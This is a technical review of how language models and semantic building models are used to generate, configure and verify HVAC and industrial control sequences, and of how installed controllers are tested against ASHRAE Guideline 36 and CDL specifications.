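A large language model can draft control logic in minutes. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used one to turn process-industry control narratives into function block diagrams, a graphical notation from the IEC 61131-3 standard that closely resembles CDL diagrams. They work for ABB, a large supplier of industrial control systems, which is building the method into its own engineering tools.

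One narrative describes a reactor in a fertilizer plant. Acid may flow in only while the reactor is between 20 and 90 percent full. An engineer would connect a block for the level sensor to a block for the controller that sets the ratio of the two inflows, so that a level outside this range stops the acid. A rule like this, in which the state of one device stops another, is called an interlock.

Spec2Control has seven steps:

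1. The engineer chooses how to divide the narrative, usually into its existing sections.
2. The software extracts the text of each section.
3. The language model works out which blocks from a library the section needs, and which of about a dozen common control strategies it describes.
4. A series of prompts has the model choose the blocks, connect them, set their parameters, and add interlocks and alarms. A final prompt checks that the result is complete.
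5. Conventional code turns the model's output into a diagram and arranges it on the page.
6. The engineer inspects and corrects the diagram in ordinary programming software.
7. After testing, the controller runs it.

The main blocks come from a tested library, so the model doesn't write the code inside them. This rules out many programming errors, but a correct block can still have the wrong input.

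Customers' narratives are confidential, so the team had a language model write ten new ones, for plants including a refinery, a paper mill, a steelworks and a wastewater works. Seven were based on textbook descriptions and three on piping diagrams. Control engineers checked the narratives, and subject experts reviewed a reference diagram for each of the narratives' 65 sections. OpenAI's GPT-5 then identified the right control strategy every time. It chose 99.6 percent of the strategy-related blocks correctly, made 98.6 percent of the connections that the strategies required, and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly.

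The few errors included a missing control valve in a pulp digester and a wrong connection to a ratio controller. In another diagram, the model routed a valve's feedback signal back into the controller. Where alarm settings were wrong, the model had either omitted or invented them. The simplified block library lacked a ready-made way to express some safety features, such as permitted ranges, so the model either improvised the logic or left the feature out. Such omissions are hard to spot because a diagram doesn't show what should have been there.

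The scores leave out what Koziolek and colleagues call "glue logic", the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks. The omission is sensible because many different versions can be correct, but glue logic is where a programmer would write "if" instead of "when". The tests also excluded start-up and shutdown procedures, and nobody simulated the finished diagrams with a plant. The high scores therefore apply mainly to standard patterns, which a model can often complete from general knowledge even if the text is vague.

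The narratives were probably also easier to read than real ones, because engineers had reviewed them before the test. The team did try the method on real projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. They report the same quality for self-contained sections with a single strategy and no sequential logic, but give no figures.

The claimed saving of 94 to 96 percent of engineering time comes from comparing five minutes of fixing obvious errors with an estimated 86 to 128 minutes of building a diagram by hand. It excludes the time needed to check that the diagram does what the narrative requires, a median of 43 minutes per section, because engineers have to do this either way. Adding this checking time to both sides reduces the saving to roughly 63 to 72 percent. That would still be large, but all these times are estimates; the checking times, for example, allow about a minute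 for each connection.

### Generating CDL modules

In *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), Wan, Lu and colleagues had models write CDL itself. Their prompts gave the inputs, the outputs and a few rules describing the required behavior. Without further help, the models mostly failed. The team continued with the most promising model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and gave it the relevant parts of the CDL library.

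Searching for those parts by meaning sometimes returned the "Or" block when the task needed "And", because the description of "Or" contained the word "and". Searching by exact block name solved the problem.

After the model wrote a module, software compiled it, ran it in a simulator, and returned any error messages so the model could try again. Two human experts then judged whether the module did what the prompt required. Each of the five tasks received six judgments over repeated trials.

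| Module | Required behavior | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller on/off | Start when the chilled water is too warm by a set margin, and stop once it is back at its setpoint | 0 of 6 |
| Bypass valve | Keep enough water flowing through the chiller | 0 of 6 |
| Cooling tower fan | Follow a different rule in each of three cooling modes | 3 of 6 |
| Plant requests | Send up to three requests for colder water, depending on the air temperature and valve position | 2 of 6 |
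| Relief damper | Limit the building's air pressure while the supply fan runs | 0 of 6 |

Wan and colleagues report an overall success rate of 83 percent, which matches these 25 favorable judgments out of 30. The sample is small and the tasks are short. All the rejections came from the two modules with the most cases to tell apart, which suggests that longer sequences would be harder. The experts expected each repair to take between one and eight hours.

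Wan and colleagues also found frequent errors in the direction of control. These were in the bypass valve and relief damper modules, so they presumably came from earlier runs. A chiller needs a minimum flow of water, so when the flow drops, the bypass valve should open to give the water another path. The generated logic closed the valve instead, which would reduce the flow further. A prompt can easily fail to specify whether a rising signal opens or closes the valve.

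ASHRAE also restricts the use of language models on Guideline 36. Its *Guideline 36* (2024), a web page for a training course, carries a notice prohibiting anyone from entering content from any ASHRAE publication into any AI tool. ASHRAE also forbids using AI to create derivative works without its written permission. A designer can describe the desired behavior in their own words, but the model then translates that paraphrase, which may contain the designer's own misreadings.

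### What a compile check catches

A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. It catches misspelled names, missing inputs and true-or-false signals wired to blocks that need numbers. Claude sometimes mixed blocks from different releases of the Modelica Buildings Library, one of which had moved a group of blocks to a package with a new name. Compiling with the right release also exposes such errors at once.

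A compiler can check a program only against the rules of the language. Those rules don't determine which way a bypass valve should move, so the program still compiles if the sign of the control error is reversed.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models turn prose descriptions into control programs. The researchers collected 301 small programs for industrial controllers and wrote a description of what each should do. Eight models then wrote programs from the descriptions, using four methods. Of 9,632 attempts, 84 percent compiled, but only 72 percent produced the same outputs as the original program. When GPT-5.5 was prompted directly, 97 percent of its programs compiled and 84 percent matched the original outputs. Returning compiler errors to the model for repair raised the share that compiled to 99 percent, but the share that matched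 stayed at 84 percent.

Most of the originals were short, with a median of 29 lines. Directly prompted attempts matched 87 percent of the time for originals of up to 20 lines, but only 49 percent of the time for those of more than 80. The researchers also wrote many of the descriptions while looking at the original code, and two engineers refined the descriptions. A typical control sequence isn't prepared this way, so the 72 percent may overstate how well the models would do with one.

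### What a simulation catches

A simulation can catch logic that is valid but behaves wrongly. An industrial controller works in scans, often several a second. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Chen and colleagues compared the outputs after every scan, which exposed brief faults. One generated program was supposed to turn on a light when a sensor detected motion, but it ran its timer before passing on the new sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late and then behaved normally.

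They examined 157 failures in which the program ran but produced a wrong output. Mistakes in updating outputs, in arithmetic, and in timing or the order of operations accounted for about two-thirds of them. Comparing outputs only at the end of each test would have missed 98 of the 157, and comparing them every fifth scan would have missed 34. Some brief errors are harmless, such as a light that comes on late, but others can start a machine, as in the Berkeley group's plant that passed through stage 2.

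A simulation also has to include the conditions under which a misreading changes the plant's behavior. Wan and colleagues published one of Claude's plant request modules next to a hand-built version, and considered the generated designs functionally equivalent to the hand-built ones. Both modules send three requests once the supply air has been more than 3 °C too warm for two minutes. In the hand-built module, the timer resets only when the temperature falls 0.1 °C below this threshold. In the generated module, any dip below the threshold resets it, so with a noisy sensor the timer may keep restarting and the module may keep sending two requests instead of three. The two modules behave alike with the smooth temperatures of a typical simulation.

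Attaching a simulated plant makes the test much more demanding. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks in which a generated program controls simulated machines that position equipment or handle workpieces. For example, a program might close a gripper, wait a fixed time and raise the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

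GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of both the easy and the medium cases, but in only 25 percent of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. On the hard tasks it also violated a safety rule in 65 percent of the runs involving positioning and 32 percent of those involving handling. These are factory tasks, and nobody has checked the simulator against real equipment, so the percentages don't carry over directly to air handlers. The drop on the hard tasks is still relevant to buildings, where several air handlers often share one chilled water plant. Later models may well do better, since GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63 percent of all cases and GPT-4o, an older model, in 2 percent.

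### What a human review catches

A reviewer can compare the program with the plant's purpose, which may not appear in the code. An engineer who knows why a chiller has a bypass valve can see that it should open when the flow drops, even if the prompt leaves this out. Reviewers can also notice a missing safety condition if they check the program against each requirement in the narrative.

The two experts don't always agree, though. In an earlier round of tests, Wan and colleagues had them both judge the same five modules, and they disagreed about two, the bypass valve and the cooling tower fan. Both experts had the same written requirements, so at least some of the disagreement must have come from how they read the requirements or the program.

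Replacing the reviewer with a language model worked badly. The model reliably found compile errors but rejected two modules that both experts had accepted. After the team revised the modules based on the model's verdicts, one expert went from accepting two of the five to accepting none. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The same misreading can end up in both the program and its test, which is a more lasting problem. Kim and colleagues describe a task in which a gripper must release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signal, X22, confirms that the receiver has it. GPT-5.5, working within an automated generate-and-check method, took X22 to mean that the receiver was ready. The program therefore waited for X22 before opening the gripper, but X22 could come on only after the gripper opened.

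The same method had also generated formal properties for the program to satisfy, and these contained the same mistake. An automatic verifier confirmed that the program satisfied them. In the simulated plant, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of three sets of conditions.

This is a single case, and Kim and colleagues don't estimate how common such errors are. But Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had models write tests before the programs. Of 138 usable sets of tests, 63 would have failed a correct program because the model had predicted at least one output wrongly. Using the tests to choose among candidate programs still raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points.

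A test therefore provides more evidence if its expected results come from someone who hasn't seen the program, ideally the designer. These results can be simple. Wan and colleagues suggest specifying whether a rising signal opens or closes a device, and adding a short example of inputs and their expected outputs. Two lines would have been enough for the gripper: it opens while X22 is off, and X22 comes on afterwards.

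## Working out which rules apply to a particular plant

Guideline 36 covers many kinds of air handler and terminal unit, with optional sensors and a choice of energy codes, and no building uses all of them. Before even a perfect translation of the guideline can run a particular building, someone has to pick the clauses that apply, fill in the numbers, and connect each input to a real sensor. If that person picks the wrong clauses, the plant will run under the wrong rules even if the contractor programs every clause correctly.

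### From the rulebook to one site's sequence

Which rules apply depends on the equipment installed, the sensors present, the local energy code and what the owner wants. An air handler without a heating coil needs no heating rules. If a room has a carbon dioxide sensor, the controller can adjust the fresh air to the number of people in the room. Otherwise, it has to assume a number. Energy codes commonly set the outdoor temperature above which free cooling must stop, and the limit varies with the climate. The owner sets the opening hours, so they can't be found by surveying the equipment.

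The result is a configured sequence, which consists of the remaining clauses, a value for each parameter, and a list of the points the controller has to read and write. Only some of the clauses apply in any one operating state, but the controller needs all of them.

The designer adapts the printed guideline to a particular unit by deleting the optional clauses that depend on a sensor or piece of equipment the unit lacks. A deletion leaves no trace, so a contractor who receives the edited document can't tell whether the designer dropped a clause because the sensor was missing or deleted it by mistake.

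CDL's conditional blocks make the deletion safer because leaving out an optional sensor also removes the logic that depends on it. But the CXF file omits the unused options, so if the owner installs the sensor later, the controller has no logic for it, and an engineer has to export the sequence again from the library version.

The Berkeley group's web tool, ctrl-flow, provides a menu interface to this mechanism. The designer selects a type of system and then answers questions about its fans, coils, sensors and controls. Each answer determines which questions appear next. The tool then fills in a template and returns the finished sequence as a Word document.

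Wetter and colleagues describe a workflow in which ctrl-flow produces the English text, the CDL diagram and a machine-readable description of the equipment. In September 2025, however, the tool could create only the English document, and only for variable-air-volume systems that follow Guideline 36. Point lists, control schematics and Modelica models were still in development. A contractor therefore still had to turn the tool's well-configured prose into code. The US Army Construction Engineering Research Laboratory is leading a project to adapt the tool for the Department of Defense, which owns about 550,000 buildings and other facilities.

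Menus cover only the configurations that their authors foresaw. Berkeley Lab's *Use Cases*, which sets out what the project's software should do, specifies that the software lets a designer whose system differs from the one Guideline 36 assumes load the standard sequence and add or delete blocks by hand. For an air handler that serves many zones, the designer enters the number of terminal units of each type, and the software makes that many copies of the control block and connects them to sensors using a mapping the designer supplies. The software should also verify that the control diagram includes every instrument the sequence needs, although the diagram may not match the building.

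### Brick and Standard 223

In an existing building, the list of points on the network is often the best evidence of what equipment is installed, but software can interpret little from the names on it. Ma, Huseynov and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brick Schema Knowledge Graph Completion Across Buildings*, give the example of AHU3_SAT_SP. An engineer will probably recognize this as the supply air temperature setpoint of air handler 3. A program can't tell that AHU3 is an air handler, and even the engineer can't tell from the name which zones the air handler serves.

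A semantic model supplies the missing information. It is a graph that records what each thing in the building is and how it relates to the others. Brick, an open vocabulary for such models, has three top-level classes: equipment, points and locations. Below them are hundreds of narrower ones, such as "mixed air temperature sensor". The most important relations are *feeds*, *hasPart* and *hasPoint*. Each fact in the graph consists of two items and a relation between them, for example:

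- air handler 3 *feeds* terminal unit 12
- air handler 3 *hasPoint* AH3_T4
- AH3_T4 *is a* mixed air temperature sensor

A program can then find the mixed air temperature sensor of each air handler, whatever the installer called it. The US Department of Energy's web page *Control Platforms* describes the idea as combining control logic for a generic building with a description of a specific building to get control logic for that specific building.

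ASHRAE's proposed Standard 223 models the plant in more physical detail than Brick does. Brick can record that an air handler feeds a terminal unit, and Standard 223 also has terms for the duct between them, the inlets and outlets it joins, and the air inside it. In Standard 223, a sensor has an observation location, which matters for temperatures because identical sensors on either side of a coil measure different things. The standard also defines how to refer to a point's BACnet object, so a program can use the description to find the live reading.

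Standard 223 was still a draft in mid-2026. *Digital and Interoperable*, a paper on how the new standards fit together, dates the standard's first public review to 2024. In June 2025, ASHRAE issued a draft, *Semantic Data Model for Analytics and Automation Applications in Buildings* (2025), for what it called the first publication review. Wetter and colleagues expected a formal vote that year, but ASHRAE (2026) instead scheduled a second review, of a 2026 draft with the same title, from 24 April to 8 June. This review covered only the changes since the previous draft, which suggests that the committee is nearly done. In October, *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) still called the standard 223P, with the P for "proposed". Brick doesn't need a formal vote, and most of the experience with real buildings comes from it.

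### One rule and one sensor

A shape constraint specifies what the graph must contain before a rule can run. Engineers usually write these constraints in the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a web standard for checking graphs. The annotations in a CDL sequence can include a shape constraint for each input and output. Wetter and colleagues suggest that software could use these constraints to connect the sequence to a building's BACnet points.

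Take a simple rule for detecting faults. While the fan runs, the temperature of the mixed air should lie between those of the return air and the outdoor air, give or take 2 °C for sensor error. The shape for this rule might require:

- exactly one mixed air temperature sensor on the air handler
- one return air temperature sensor
- one outdoor air temperature sensor, on the unit or shared by the building
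- a BACnet address for each

Suppose the installer named the mixed air sensor AH3_T4 and someone labeled it correctly in the graph. The shape passes, the software looks up the address, and the rule runs despite the obscure name.

Suppose the label is instead on AH3_T5, which is really the supply air sensor on the far side of the coils. The graph still contains one sensor of each kind, so the shape passes. The table shows what happens on two invented days.

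| | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air | 2 °C | 32 °C |
| Return air | 21 °C | 24 °C |
| Mixed air (T4) | 12 °C | 26 °C |
| Supply air (T5), labeled as mixed | 18 °C | 13 °C |
| Result of the rule | No alarm | False alarm |

On the cold day, 18 °C is between 2 and 21 °C, so the rule raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if the real mixed air sensor had failed. On the hot day, the supply air is far colder than both the outdoor and the return air because it has just passed over the cooling coil. The rule raises an alarm, and a technician inspects a working damper. If an engineer sets the system up in January, the error may not show for months.

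A technician could settle the matter in a few minutes by opening the heating valve with the fan running and watching both readings. T5 would rise and T4 would hardly move. Berkeley Lab lists correct "point-to-point testing", from the device in the field to the operator's screen, among the preconditions for checking a terminal unit's controller, so its verification procedure relies on somebody having already caught this error.

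In the third case, the graph contains no mixed air sensor, so the shape fails. This is better than a deleted paragraph because the software can report which rule it had to leave out and why. Somebody still has to inspect the air handler to find out whether it lacks the sensor or the graph merely omits it. If the sensor is missing, the owner can buy one or do without the rule.

The rule could never raise an alarm if a programmer took the shortcut of calculating the mixed air temperature from the other two. If 30 percent of the air comes from outdoors, the estimate is 0.3 times the outdoor temperature plus 0.7 times the return temperature. A weighted average of two numbers always lies between them, so the estimate would always pass. The programmer could still publish it as a point labeled mixed air and satisfy the shape, so the building would appear to have a working check.

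A correct label doesn't guarantee a usable reading, either. Jung distinguishes between points that a graph declares, points that it links to recorded data, and points whose data are good enough to use. A shape normally checks only the graph, so a sensor that lost its connection months ago can still pass.

Jung measured how much this matters for AI systems that answer questions about buildings, using a set of 76 steps that range from reporting a temperature to naming the cause of a fault. In a simulated office, the data could support 64 percent of the steps and an AI agent managed 62 percent, so missing data held it back far more than its own mistakes, except in naming causes. In 37 real buildings with public Brick graphs and linked data, the median building could support only 16 percent of the steps, or about 12. In a larger group of 45 buildings, sensors without linked data lowered the score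 in 15.

These buildings are not a random sample, and a public copy of a graph may lack links that the owner's copy has. The figure also describes questions rather than control rules. Still, a designer who assumes that an existing building can supply everything Guideline 36 needs will probably have to delete a lot.

### Labeling the points

All of this depends on someone first labeling the points and working out what is connected to what. Purdue University's *Research* page on commercial buildings calls this the most time-consuming step of any analytics project and says that engineers mostly do it by hand. Old buildings have the worst records and need the most work, but the page notes that semantic models mainly target new construction, where the design files already contain much of the information.

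Language models look well suited to the job, since much of it consists of guessing what an abbreviation means. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Brick-DICL*, had models assign points from two buildings to Brick's 936 classes. The method has two stages:

1. The software finds the 15 most similar points among those that people have already labeled, shows them to the model as examples, and gets a first guess.
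2. It retrieves the 20 classes closest to that guess. The model narrows these to five and then to a ranked list of three.

Several models do this independently, and where they disagree too much, the software sends the point to a human reviewer. The method beat eight alternatives on both buildings. Qian and colleagues present the accuracy in charts rather than as numbers, but how they scored it matters more here than how high it was.

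An answer counted as correct if it named the parent of the right class. A model that labels T4 as an "air temperature sensor" could thus get full marks, but a rule that searches for a mixed air temperature sensor won't find T4. One of the two main measures counted a point as correct if the right class was anywhere in the top three. A list of three helps a reviewer who can pick from it, but not a controller, which has to read one point. The labeled examples also came from the same building as the test points, so somebody had to label part of each building first.

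The disagreement check can also miss errors. Qian and colleagues favor the filter that flagged the fewest points, and it can accept a point even if the models' first choices differ. No filter based on disagreement can catch an error that all the models share. If an installer swapped the names of T4 and T5, every model would mislabel both sensors despite reading their names correctly.

The graph needs connections as well as labels, because applying a rule also requires knowing which air handler a sensor belongs to. Engineers often work this out by tracing dozens of pages of mechanical drawings. Ma and colleagues tried to infer these connections from the rest of the graph. They hid some of the *feeds*, *hasPart* and *hasPoint* relations in graphs of real buildings and tested three methods of recovering them, none of which was a language model. A neural network that works directly on the graph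 did best on buildings that were left out of its training data but came from the same collection. On two other collections, no method was reliably best, and performance varied with the type of relation.

The test was also easier than the real task because the researchers mixed only ten false connections with each true one. In a building with 50 air handlers of the same type, every mixed air sensor has 49 wrong units it could belong to. Ma and colleagues note that some of their scores depend on the ratio of false to true connections.

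Neither study reports an accuracy figure that would justify skipping the human check. Newer models will interpret point names better, but they can't recover information the installer left out of the name. An agent that can open a valve and see which temperature changes would have better evidence, provided the owner lets it experiment on the plant.

### The Berkeley demonstration

In *Field Demonstration of the Brick Ontology* (2023), Roa, Raftery and colleagues in Berkeley, California, used Brick to describe the plant in a real building, BACnet to communicate with it, Guideline 36 for the rules and CDL to execute them. The building has four stories, about 3,600 square meters of heated and cooled space, and offices for about 150 people. Two gas boilers supply hot water to heated floors and ceilings, eight heat pumps and two air handlers.

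The team connected a small computer to the building's control network and scanned it for points. It then built the Brick model in five steps:

1. Collect the scattered records about the building.
2. Organize them into manageable formats.
3. Convert them into a Brick graph.
4. Have software infer facts that the graph implies but doesn't state.
5. Check that the graph uses Brick's classes and relations correctly.

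They installed a trim-and-respond rule, this time to control the hot water temperature. At start-up, the program queries the Brick model for all the equipment that uses hot water from the boilers, then finds each unit's valve and BACnet address. It reads the valves every five minutes. Each unit that is running with its valve more than 95 percent open counts as one request for hotter water. The CDL block ignores the first two requests and calculates a new setpoint between 32 and 54 °C. The program then writes the setpoint to the boiler plant.

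The controls started on 30 November 2021 and were still running in late March 2023. In the first winter they made little difference, because there were usually enough requests to keep the water near its upper limit. In milder weather the setpoint moved through its full range. Gas cost 20 to 45 percent less per month from December to April than in the same months of 2017 to 2019. Roa and colleagues did not set out to measure savings, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new rule from those of the weather, gas prices or the number of people in the building. The old setpoints were also high, since the building manager had raised them and sometimes fixed the water at 54 °C.

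Roa and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that conventional mapping costs several hundred dollars per point, but they didn't record their own hours. They warn that modeling an existing building can be "a significant undertaking" if the information isn't readily available, and they expect the effort to be worthwhile when several applications share the model. That is plausible, but a demonstration with one application in one building can't show it. The queries contain no point names from this building, so the same program should run elsewhere once somebody has built an accurate Brick model there and chosen suitable temperature limits.

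The team also left most of the plant's rules alone. Guideline 36 covers when to start and stop the boilers and pumps, but the Berkeley program did not control this because exposing the necessary points would have required a major overhaul of the building automation system. The sensors and records therefore determined which rules the site could have, and here they supported rules for only one setpoint.

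### Dropped rules and outdated ones

In the Berkeley design, a small omission from the graph could also change the plant's behavior without causing an error message. If the graph had left out one of the eight heat pumps, the query would have returned seven, and the program would have run normally without counting the eighth one's requests. The setpoint rises only when there are at least three requests, and in March 2022 they averaged 2.8. Losing one could easily have kept the water too cool for the room that needed it.

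Testing the controller against its configured sequence would not catch this mistake, because the test doesn't check the list of hot water users. It also would not catch a clause that the designer deleted by accident. A simple remedy is to list every clause that the configuration left out, with the reason for each. A technician can then check a reason such as "no mixed air sensor" by looking at the equipment.

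Buildings also change after the engineers leave. A tenant moves a wall, and two rooms end up on a different air handler. A contractor replaces a coil and puts the temperature sensor back on the wrong side. The graph still describes the old arrangement and passes every shape, because shapes check the graph against requirements, not against the building. The Berkeley program ran its queries once, at start-up, and kept the answers in memory to save time. Even if someone had corrected the graph, the program would have used the old answers until the next restart.

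Guideline 36 also changes. In August 2026, ASHRAE opened a public review of an addendum that fixes a bug in the ventilation logic for dual duct boxes, a type of terminal unit, when they use one particular option. To find out whether a building has the bug, its owner needs to know which edition the designer worked from, whether the building has dual duct boxes, and which option the designer chose for them. The configured sequence should contain these answers, if the contractor's program still matches it. For buildings where it may not, Berkeley Lab's use cases include a tool that would translate the installed program back into a written sequence. An engineer could run the tool periodically and compare the results, but this would not reveal that a program reads the wrong sensor, because every translation would look the same.

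## Testing an installed controller against its specification

An engineer who has a configured sequence in CDL can check a building's controller without reading the contractor's code. In a replay test, the engineer runs the sequence on a computer with the inputs the controller received and compares the outputs with the controller's. CDL requires computation to be deterministic, so a difference larger than the tolerance points to a mistake in the program, its settings or the test.

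### Recording and replaying

Wetter, Gautier and colleagues, in *Verification of Control Sequences within OpenBuildingControl*, a 2019 conference paper, describe how a commissioning agent would do this:

1. Record the controller's inputs and outputs, such as temperatures, setpoints and valve commands. The record has to be varied enough to cover typical operation and frequent enough to show fast changes.
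2. Copy the controller's parameters, such as the gains of its loops, into the CDL specification.
3. Convert the units. Many American controllers work in degrees Fahrenheit and percentages, whereas CDL uses metric units and fractions from 0 to 1.
4. Run the specification with the recorded inputs.
5. Compare its outputs with the recorded ones, within chosen tolerances for time and value.

The agent works from a stored file, so anyone can repeat the test exactly, and the test software needs no access to the live control system. Designers who discussed the method with the Berkeley group also wanted plots, for example of the outdoor damper's position against the outdoor temperature. If the signals match, the plots add no information about the program, but they may help a designer notice that the specification itself doesn't suit the building.

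The inputs can also come from a simulation. Software then writes them to the controller over BACnet and records the controller's response, which suits a manufacturer testing a product on a bench. The engineer can suspend the comparison while an output doesn't matter, such as a supply air setpoint when the fan is off. The tool does this by setting both signals to zero for that period so that they agree, according to a January 2025 working report by Wetter and colleagues. To judge the result, a reader therefore needs to know how much of the record the tool skipped.

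### The error formula

The Berkeley group wrote a free tool for the comparison, called funnel, which it distributes as *pyfunnel*. The tool draws a rectangle around each point of the specification's output. Half the rectangle's width is the time tolerance, and half its height is the value tolerance. The tool then joins the outer corners of the rectangles into an upper limit, y_up, and a lower limit, y_low. For a recorded output y, the error at time t is

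e(t) = max(0, y(t) − y_up(t)) − min(0, y(t) − y_low(t))

If the output is above the upper limit, the first term gives the excess. If it is below the lower limit, the second term gives the shortfall, and the minus sign makes it positive. Between the limits, the error is zero. The controller passes if the error is zero throughout the record.

In an invented example, the specification requires a fan to run at 50 percent speed for one minute, speed up steadily to 74 percent over the next two minutes, and then stay there. The tolerances are 10 seconds and 2 percentage points.

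| Time (s) | Specification (%) | Allowed range (%) | Controller (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 48 to 52 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 56 | 52 to 60 | 53 | 0 |
| 150 | 68 | 64 to 72 | 65 | 0 |
| 210 | 74 | 72 to 76 | 79 | 3 |
| 270 | 74 | 72 to 76 | 71 | 1 |

At 150 seconds, the controller is 3 points below the specification but passes, because the specified fan speed is rising by 2 points every 10 seconds and the time tolerance therefore widens the permitted range by 2 points on each side. At 270 seconds, the controller is again 3 points low, but the specified speed is constant, so the time tolerance makes no difference. Its speed of 71 is 1 point below the lower limit of 72, so it fails. It also fails at 210 seconds, where it is 79 − 76 = 3 points outside the permitted range.

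The choice of tolerances can decide the result. With a value tolerance of 5 points, this controller would have passed.

### A cooling valve in June

In June 2018, the group tried the method on a cooling valve in a building on its own campus. It recorded data from the controller every five seconds for three days. The group had written the CDL specification from the program already in the controller, so the test could show that the method worked, but not that the contractor had followed the designer's instructions.

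To match the two control loops, the group multiplied the installed loop's proportional gain by 9/5 because that loop measured temperature in Fahrenheit. The two products also used opposite conventions for the direction of control, so the CDL loop needed a different setting. An error in either adjustment could have made a correct controller fail the test.

With tolerances of 1 second and 1 percent, the two valve signals nearly coincided. The error stayed below 2 percent and appeared less than 2 percent of the time, only when the system started up after a long shutdown. Wetter and colleagues count this as a success, although the valve would have failed under the rule in the group's 2022 paper, which required every error to be zero. They expect practical tolerances to be considerably wider. They also suggest running the comparison continuously, which would reveal an override that an operator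 forgot to release.

They attribute the small remaining difference to the commercial product's loop, which updates at fixed intervals and has a proprietary method of preventing windup. Windup occurs when a loop keeps accumulating error while the valve is already fully open or closed. Proprietary loops are a general problem for replay because the specification contains a different loop. The working report proposes that the vendor supply an executable copy of its loop for the customer to put into the specification. It proposes the same for a vendor's block that uses machine learning to decide when to start warming a building. For such a block, a passed test confirms only that the controller behaves like the copy the vendor supplied.

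### One hour on a test bench

The 2022 paper reports a bench test of a commercial controller, Automated Logic's OptiFlex G5CE, running a program for a single-zone air handler. For one hour, Wetter and colleagues compared the controller's fan speed setpoint with the one the CDL specification computed from the same inputs. At around 250 seconds, the controller's setpoint went outside the tolerance.

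The CDL sequence has no internal state, so the researchers concluded that the program or its settings probably differed from the specification. Part of the difference likely arose because the two modules being compared did not perform the same calculations. The commercial module calculated its own heating and cooling signals, using a control loop on the room temperature, while the CDL module received these signals as inputs from another module.

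A control loop also stores accumulated error, so the commercial module did have an internal state, and its starting value may have contributed to the difference. Wetter and colleagues do not explain the rest of the difference and recommend inspecting the logic and its settings. They also suggest that Guideline 36 list the inputs and outputs of each sequence, so that programmers would put the boundaries in the same places.

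A companion test used the same model of controller to check the temperature setpoint of a terminal unit. Its chart also shows a failure, near 60 seconds, but the group inserted this error deliberately to show what a failed test looks like. The failure is therefore not evidence that the product is faulty or that the method can find faults nobody planted.

### Forcing a plant into a mode

A replay test depends on the weather and occupant behavior during the recording. In an active functional test, an engineer changes inputs or setpoints to force the plant into a chosen mode and checks the response against an expected result written down in advance.

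A test covers different parts of the system depending on which value the engineer changes. If the engineer raises the supply air setpoint and the air gets warmer, the program, the valve and the coil must all be working to some extent. Overwriting the temperature reading mainly tests the program, because the program then reacts to a number unrelated to the actual air temperature.

Ferretti and colleagues ran such tests at NIST in 2019 on a testbed that connects real controllers to a simulated building, in this case a small office with six zones. The program came from RP-1455, the research project behind Guideline 36, so it lacked some of the guideline's later additions.

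At first, several of the values that the test software wrote had no effect on the controllers, because the control program used internal variables that nobody had connected to the corresponding BACnet points. The software could monitor what the controller did but could not change those inputs, so the researchers had to modify the control program before they could test it. An operator who tried to override the same inputs during a breakdown would have had the same problem.

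After this change, the supply air test went well. The script raised the setpoint by 2.8 °C every 20 minutes, three times, and then lowered it in the same steps. The air temperature was within half a degree of the setpoint at every check. An air handler's setpoint rarely changes by 8.3 °C in an hour, so a record of ordinary operation would probably not have included such a change.

The trim-and-respond test found a fault in the size of the controller's adjustments to the duct pressure setpoint. The script raised the airflow setpoints of two zones until their terminal units sent requests for more pressure. The pressure setpoint rose, then fell after the requests stopped, roughly as the rule requires. But it moved by 15.5 pascals per step in both directions, whereas the guideline specifies a trim of 12 pascals and a response that grows with each extra request. Ferretti and colleagues counted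 four requests above the threshold, yet the controller responded as if there were one. The parameters had all been entered correctly, so checking the settings would not have revealed the fault. The researchers suspect that a fixed value inside the program was overriding the entered parameters.

The script's expected rise of 15 pascals also looks wrong. If trim and response combine as they do in the CDL version, four extra requests should produce a rise of 20 pascals, which is the maximum response of 32 less the trim of 12. An automatic comparison with a tolerance of 1 pascal would have passed the faulty controller.

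The other tests had mixed results:

- **Freeze protection.** The guideline requires the fans to stop, the outdoor damper to close and the cooling valve to open fully, while the heating valve modulates. The controller failed to respond this way. The researchers expected this, because the older program did not include the guideline's freeze protection.
- **Fan shutdown.** When the building was unoccupied, the program told the fan to stop but did not set its speed command to zero. The fan would not have run, but a test that looked only at the speed command would have reached the wrong conclusion.
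- **Fault alarms.** The scripts triggered 13 of the guideline's 15 alarms for abnormal operation. The older program lacked the other two. To set the alarms off, the scripts faked large errors, such as a mixed air temperature 8.3 °C too low, so the tests don't show how small a fault the alarms would catch.

Ferretti and colleagues conclude that the program complied fully except where the guideline had changed since the research project. This is too generous, because they themselves attribute the trim-and-respond fault to a value in the program, not to a change in the guideline.

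### A standard test for manufacturers' programs

Some manufacturers now supply their installers with libraries of Guideline 36 programs. California's 2025 building code requires the contractor to start from a certified library for a few energy measures, but certification is currently based on the manufacturer's own declaration and supporting documents.

*Fast Lanes and On-Ramps* (Cheng, Eubanks and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft test that could replace this declaration. At each step, the software writes a value to every input of a physical controller and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The steps are grouped into blocks, and each block starts by bringing the controller to a known state, whatever it was doing before. This solves the problem of the unknown starting state, at least on a bench.

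The testers developed the test using NIST's software and one manufacturer's program for a terminal unit with reheat. Most of the early failures were false alarms caused by wrongly connected points, incorrect controller configuration, or mistakes in the scripts and software. Once the testers had fixed these problems, more than 90 percent of the checks in each block passed. The remaining failures included both real discrepancies and further faults in the test equipment, so the pass rate does not measure how much of the program was correct.

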